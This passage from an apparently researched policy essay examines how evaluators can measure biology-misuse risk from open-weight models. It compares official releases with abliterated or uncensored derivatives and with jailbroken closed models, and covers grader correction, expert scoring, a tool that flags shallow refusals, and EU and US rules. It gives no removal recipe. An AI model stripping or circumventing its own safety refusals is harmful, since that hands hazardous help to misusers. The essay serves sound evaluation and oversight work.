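A reference variant avoids both problems if the evaluator has actually removed the refusals. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found that developers often leave it unclear whether they have done so. Meta reported some cybersecurity tests of models "without guardrails", but those models still refused some requests. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of its models without stating how often they refused. Young's *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) shows that some models still refuse more than others after abliteration, so evaluators need to measure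 the refusal rate of each variant.

Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that making such a variant creates a security risk, but they think developers can manage it by restricting access. The added risk is probably small if similar derivatives are already online. It is larger if the evaluator has also taught the model more biology, or if the official model has not yet been released. OpenAI kept its altered versions of gpt-oss private, and Wallace and colleagues described their training method only in general terms.

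Evaluators could score open-weight models on capability alone, assuming that each would answer every question. They can measure capability with multiple-choice questions that models rarely refuse, so they don't need an uncensored or abliterated version. But a developer who found a way to make refusals survive modification would get no credit for it.

Scoring the original and modified versions of each open-weight model separately takes the most work because evaluators have to test both. But it still gives developers credit for safety training, and it shows how much of that training's effect remains after tampering.

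### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator compares three invented models. Alder and Birch are open-weight, and Cedar is closed. Cedar has the most biology knowledge and refuses most often, followed by Alder and then Birch.

| Measurement | Alder (open) | Birch (open) | Cedar (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance as published | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Average compliance of popular derivatives | 75% | 90% | None available |
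| Compliance after a fixed effort to get past safeguards | 96% | 98% | 35% |
| Accuracy on biology questions | 80% | 55% | 90% |

Evaluators use the fixed effort to make reference variants of Alder and Birch, but to jailbreak Cedar, because nobody outside the company can alter its weights. The next table shows how each design would order the models. For the last design, effective dangerous capability is compliance multiplied by accuracy.

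| Design | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Order, highest score first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official releases with a caveat | 20% | 70% | 10% | Birch, Alder, Cedar |
| Popular derivatives | 75% | 90% | 10% | Birch, Alder, Cedar |
| Reference variant | 96% | 98% | 35% | Birch and Alder about equal, then Cedar |
| Capability score alone | 80% | 55% | 90% | Cedar, Alder, Birch |
| Separate scores, as published | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.09 | Birch, Alder, Cedar |
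| Separate scores, after the fixed effort | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.32 | Alder, Birch, Cedar |

Birch looks worst in an ordinary refusal test. Once someone has removed the refusals from both open models, Alder and Birch, Alder becomes the greater concern because it answers almost as often as Birch and has more knowledge. Cedar has the highest capability score, but readers would be misled if they took that score as a ranking of what the public can get, because Cedar's provider still controls access to its knowledge.

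The two-point difference between Alder and Birch after refusal removal is too small to interpret. With 400 requests per model, the 95% margin of error on that difference would be about 2.4 points if the results were independent. The gap between 0.77 and 0.54 comes entirely from the difference in accuracy, since Birch complies slightly more often than Alder.

These products are only a rough guide, because accuracy on knowledge questions may not predict accuracy on dangerous requests. An evaluator who can afford expert grading should report the share of requests that each version answered correctly alongside its compliance rate.

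### Choosing the derivatives

An evaluator who samples derivatives first needs a sampling frame, the full list from which the sample comes. A workable frame might include every derivative of the tested models that appears on named sites on a stated date and whose description suggests that someone reduced its refusals. The evaluator should publish the inclusion rules but not the resulting list.

Evaluators could test the few most downloaded derivatives of each official release, which a casual user is likely to find, and add several at random from the rest to see how much the others differ. Download counts are a reasonable way to choose the first group, although they include repeat downloads and automated requests.

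The evaluator must then trace each derivative to its source, because a model's page may name the wrong parent or none. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers can now reconstruct models' family trees from the weights alone, and statistical tests can show whether two models were trained independently. These methods could reveal that a supposed derivative of Alder came from another model.

Duplicates can distort an average considerably. Suppose an evaluator finds ten repositories. Seven hold copies of one derivative with a compliance rate of 95%, two hold copies of a derivative at 70%, and the last holds one at 60%. The average is 86.5% over repositories but 75% over distinct derivatives. Identical files are easy to detect. Quantised copies are harder to detect because their weights differ from the original's, so knowing their lineage helps identify them.

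Evaluators cannot currently test every derivative. Casper and colleagues list evaluating thousands of models as an unsolved problem, partly because the models differ so much in design and new ones keep appearing. Very large models are expensive to test even one at a time. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights would take up 1,400 gigabytes and require at least eighteen processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

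### Matching the settings

Evaluators should run an official release and its derivative at the same numerical precision, with the same chat template, system prompt and answer length limit. Otherwise they may mistake the effect of different settings for the effect of removing refusals. This happened in Fafuła's pilot, where the models' compression was mismatched.

Biology refusals can depend heavily on these settings. In *BioRefusalAudit*, DeLeeuw (2026) sent 75 biology requests to a small Gemma 4 model. It refused 65 of them with the official chat format and none without it. When DeLeeuw limited answers to 80 tokens, no response from this model or a Gemma 2 model counted as a refusal. An evaluator who used the official chat format for only one version could therefore find a large difference between two identical sets of weights.

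A second run of popular derivatives, exactly as people download them, would show what users get.

The makers of uncensored models may have trained them on well-known safety tests, so evaluators should keep some questions private. According to *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, SecureBio's principles for independent testing call for such held-out questions. SecureBio's tests also contain canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that can reveal whether a test has leaked into a model's training data.

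### Checking the graders

Language models usually grade refusal tests, and evaluators usually check these graders on answers from official releases. Stripped variants may write differently, leaving out the warnings that a grader has learned to detect or producing fluent nonsense. Graders can also malfunction. In DeLeeuw's first run, a malfunctioning grader wrongly labelled 29 of 75 responses as refusals, and DeLeeuw had to regrade the stored responses.

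The evaluator should therefore have people label a random sample of answers from both versions without knowing which version wrote them. The labels give two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of compliant answers that the grader recognises as compliant, and specificity is the share of refusals that it recognises as refusals. The evaluator can then correct the measured rate:

corrected compliance = (measured compliance + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

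Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, and it measures 30% compliance for an official release and 90% for its stripped variant. Correcting for the grader's errors gives rates of about 24% and 94%, so the difference grows from 60 points to about 71. If the grader makes different errors on the stripped variant, the evaluator must use separate sensitivity and specificity values for each version.

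### Scoring the answers

Automatic graders are less suited to judging whether a laboratory procedure would work, so evaluators need experts vetted for competence and security. The experts should score correctness and completeness without knowing which version produced each answer. They should also record whether an error would make the whole answer useless, because a mostly correct answer can still fail.

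Evaluators can learn the most from the stripped variant's answers to requests that the official release refused, because these show whether the refusals prevented competent help. Scoring only the requests that both versions answered would leave these answers out.

Expert grading is slow. If two experts each spend fifteen minutes on each of 400 answers, they need 200 hours in total for one model. Grading a random sample of 80 answers would take 40 hours, but the margin of error would be wider.

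Evaluators can reduce the cost and hazard of a comparison by using harmless questions that require skills similar to those needed for hazardous ones. Experts can then compare versions without producing a collection of dangerous answers. Most of OpenAI's biology tests of gpt-oss used such harmless questions, and Wallace and colleagues saw substantial refusals on only one of the four main tests. Evaluators could use a smaller set of openly hazardous questions, kept under tight security, to check whether the results also hold for hazardous questions.

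A biology test could also compare the answers with web search results, as the Tech Against Terrorism pilot did, though this would still not measure uplift.

### Uncertainty and repeat tests

Counting repeated runs as independent results makes a refusal test look more precise than it is. A test that runs each of 400 requests ten times produces 4,000 responses, but the ten responses to the same request are usually similar. If they were identical, the test would have only 400 independent results, and at a compliance rate of 90%, the 95% margin of error would be about three points. Treating all 4,000 responses as independent would give a margin of about one point.

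Compliance rates can vary with the method used to remove refusals, and testing more requests does not reduce this uncertainty. The evaluator should make at least two variants by different methods and report the range of their compliance rates. The highest rate is the best evidence of what the weights make available, but it tends to be slightly too high because picking the top score favors variants that scored well by chance. Choosing the variant on half of the requests and scoring it on the other half avoids this bias.

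Casper and colleagues warn that results also depend on small details of the tampering method, and that researchers disagree about how to measure an attacker's effort. An evaluator should therefore state a budget in working hours and computing cost, because a failed attempt to remove refusals means little without one. The evaluator can publish this budget without revealing the method.

Every result needs a date because, although the official release's weights do not change, methods for removing refusals may improve and better derivatives may appear. An evaluator could test on the day of release, again after a month, and then every six months. Closed models need retesting too, because their providers can change the safeguards at any time.

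### Treating closed models fairly

A comparison that removes an open-weight model's safeguards but leaves a closed model's on mixes two questions: how capable each model is and what help a user can get from it. To compare capability, the evaluator should turn off the safeguards on both.

The British and American government testing institutes did roughly this when they jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3 in July 2026 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They tested the closed US models with system-level safeguards disabled, to reduce refusals and measure the models' full capability, and noted that the public versions have these safeguards enabled.

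The institutes tested the original Kimi K3, not a stripped variant, before Moonshot AI published the weights. The model's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed none of 41 exploit tasks at the most serious level, while the US models completed an average of 20.

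With their filters on, the US models might have refused many of these tasks, which would have made Kimi K3 look closer to the leading models than it was. Turning the filters off made the capability comparison fairer, but it did not show what an ordinary customer could get from the US models. Disabling filters may leave trained refusals in place, so the US models' scores could still be slightly too low.

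The UK AISI and CAISI assessment of Kimi K3 was preliminary and covered only cyberattacks. They ran only some of their usual tests because of how the model was hosted, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark, so they reported a wider confidence interval for it. A biology comparison could also test models with safeguards disabled and state its uncertainty openly.

To measure what users can get, evaluators should put as much effort into getting past refusals in closed models as in open ones. For Cedar, a closed model, they could report its compliance as sold, its compliance after a fixed number of hours of jailbreaking, and its accuracy with refusals turned off. The last result would show what someone could gain by stealing the weights, but it does not belong in a ranking of public access.

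Outside evaluators can rarely get this last result on their own. Bowen and colleagues found that independent evaluators mostly test closed models through their public APIs, with the safeguards in place. A fair test therefore requires the developer's cooperation. If the developer refuses, the report should leave that cell of the table blank and give the reason.

### Publishing without writing a guide

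Anyone looking for a permissive model could use a table of named derivatives in order of compliance to choose which one to download. Adding accuracy scores would be worse, because they would also identify the most competent models. Evaluators can avoid this by publishing aggregate results for each official release's derivatives, such as the number tested and the median and range of their compliance rates. These results are enough to compare developers' releases.

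Small groups need extra care because a change in the average can reveal a single derivative's compliance rate. Suppose an evaluator reports an average rate of 80% for five derivatives, then adds a newly popular one and reports 83% for six. The first five rates add up to 400 and all six add up to 498, so anyone can work out that the new derivative complied 98% of the time. Rounding the averages, or replacing the whole sample at each update, makes individual rates harder to work out.

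Topic-by-topic results can be risky too, since they may show which dangerous subjects a derivative handles best. Evaluators could share these confidentially with government institutes and hosting sites. Bowen and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for developers, in which government institutes would receive the full methods and results and publish summaries.

Outside researchers cannot check a result if the evaluator keeps confidential which models it tested. A second vetted team could repeat the test on the same files and publish whether it got similar figures. The evaluator could also privately record digital fingerprints of the files, so that an auditor could later confirm which versions it tested.

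### Gauging refusals without removing them

Evaluators would have less need to make stripped variants if they could tell from the official release how easily its refusals could be removed. DeLeeuw built BioRefusalAudit for a related purpose at a weekend research event in April 2026. It compares a model's response with the model's internal activity during writing, and counts a refusal as shallow if features associated with hazardous biology stay active while the model refuses.

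The tool sorts internal features into five groups, including biology, hazardous content and refusal. It then calculates a divergence score:

D = 1 − cos(observed activity, activity expected from the response)

The cosine measures how closely two patterns point in the same direction. D is 0 when the model's internal activity matches the activity predicted from its response, and it rises towards 2 as the two diverge. A refusal with a high D would be shallow by this measure.

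The formula for D includes the response's label, so refusals and compliant answers would score differently even if the model's internal activity were the same for every request. In the small Gemma 4 model, refusals averaged 0.249 and compliant answers 0.896, with no overlap. Scores barely varied within each group, with standard deviations of 0.004 and 0.001. The gap may therefore show little beyond whether the model refused, which a reader could see from its answer.

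For the Gemma 2 model, D was higher on average for hazardous requests than for ordinary biology. But DeLeeuw had calibrated the score on the same 75 requests, and the order reversed after calibration on a differently worded set. In a follow-up with 100 ordinary biology requests, features linked to refusal were active in 82 cases where the model answered. DeLeeuw suggests that these features may detect biology in general rather than danger.

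BioRefusalAudit cannot yet replace testing a stripped variant. DeLeeuw calculated D for only two small models and did not test whether a high score predicts how many refusals someone can remove. Researchers could test this by scoring a range of official releases, stripping them all, and checking whether the scores predict the remaining refusal rates. If they did, evaluators could use the tool to decide which models to strip first.

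A user could also misuse the tool to search for wordings that get past a model's refusals, so DeLeeuw restricts access to the most sensitive requests. The findings on chat format and answer length are more useful to evaluators today, because ordinary tests are enough to check them.

### Proposals for reporting

Bowen and colleagues want developers to report results before and after adding safeguards. They sort models by whether each one has dangerous capabilities without safeguards and whether it refuses dangerous requests with safeguards. A model that has dangerous capabilities but refuses reliably may be suitable for a controlled API but not for open release. A model without dangerous capabilities may be safe to publish even if it refuses little, though its developer would need better safeguards for more capable successors.

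They illustrated this with a small chemistry test of four closed models, using about 400 multiple-choice questions to estimate knowledge and 39 dangerous open-ended requests to measure compliance. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o got 70% to 75% of the knowledge questions right, but o1 complied with only 10% to 15% of the dangerous requests, while GPT-4o complied with about half. If the limit for open release were 60% accuracy, both would be too capable, and only o1 would refuse enough for a controlled API. If the limit were 80%, all four models would pass.

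The example shows why evaluators should report both measurements and how much the verdict depends on where they set the limit. Bowen and colleagues chose their limits for illustration, and 39 requests are too few to estimate rates precisely.

Under a later proposal, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (June 2026), developers would use shared benchmarks. They would report refusals by type of biological risk, mistaken refusals of harmless requests, how easily someone can bypass the safeguards, and how the model performs once they are bypassed.

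GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, also recommends judging safeguards separately for each major way of offering a model. An open-weight model would then get one result for a filtered API and another for the downloaded weights. Testing the stripped variant would provide evidence of how the weights perform after the safeguards are bypassed.

Adam Hadley, the executive director of Tech Against Terrorism, wants developers to try removing the refusals from their own frontier models before publishing the weights, and then report the results. If the refusals can be removed and the model is highly capable, he thinks a controlled release, or no release, may be proportionate.

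Hadley writes that he knows of no major open-weight release with a published test of this kind. OpenAI's gpt-oss is a counterexample, since in August 2025 Wallace and colleagues published the results of removing its refusals. OpenAI writes in the model card that a rigorous assessment should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model.

Hadley is right that such tests are rare. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with hostile retraining before release. Thinking Machines has since described a test of Inkling but gave no scores. OpenAI's study focused on what the altered model could do and did not measure how much effort different removal methods required, which a test of resistance would need to show.

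### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring tests of uncensored or abliterated variants. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The chapter therefore does not cover many smaller open-weight models.

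CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Code is voluntary. Companies must still meet the legal duties behind it, but they may show compliance in other ways. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later.

Several provisions in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* bear on altered weights:

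- Safety measures must be robust enough for the way the company releases the model, and the chapter gives fine-tuning attacks as an example of what they should withstand.
- The company's report to the EU's AI Office must compare the risks with safeguards in place against those of the "fully elicited" model, meaning one tested in a way that brings out its full abilities.
- Independent evaluators must normally get access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as one trained without refusals, if it exists.
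- The list of possible sources of risk includes "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails".

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises a further requirement that tests match the abilities of people who might misuse the model. Fine-tuning is one of the suggested methods. A company would find it hard to meet this standard for an advanced open-weight model without testing a version whose refusals it had removed.

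But the chapter does not explicitly require abliteration or tests of community-made derivatives. It suggests monitoring software repositories after release, as one of many examples. Companies send their full results to the AI Office but need to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. An outside evaluator may therefore never see the figures needed for a comparison.

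The United States has no equivalent federal requirement. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, would have required developers to take reasonable care that their models and any derivatives did not pose unreasonable risks of critical harm. Bowen and colleagues note that the bill did not explicitly require results from before and after safety measures.

A June 2026 executive order called for federal agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release, with classified tests of cyber capabilities. In December the news site Transformer described three major bills before Congress that would create government evaluations of frontier AI and allow the government to block dangerous models. None of these bills is law, so they do not yet require any developer to test a version of its model with the refusals removed.
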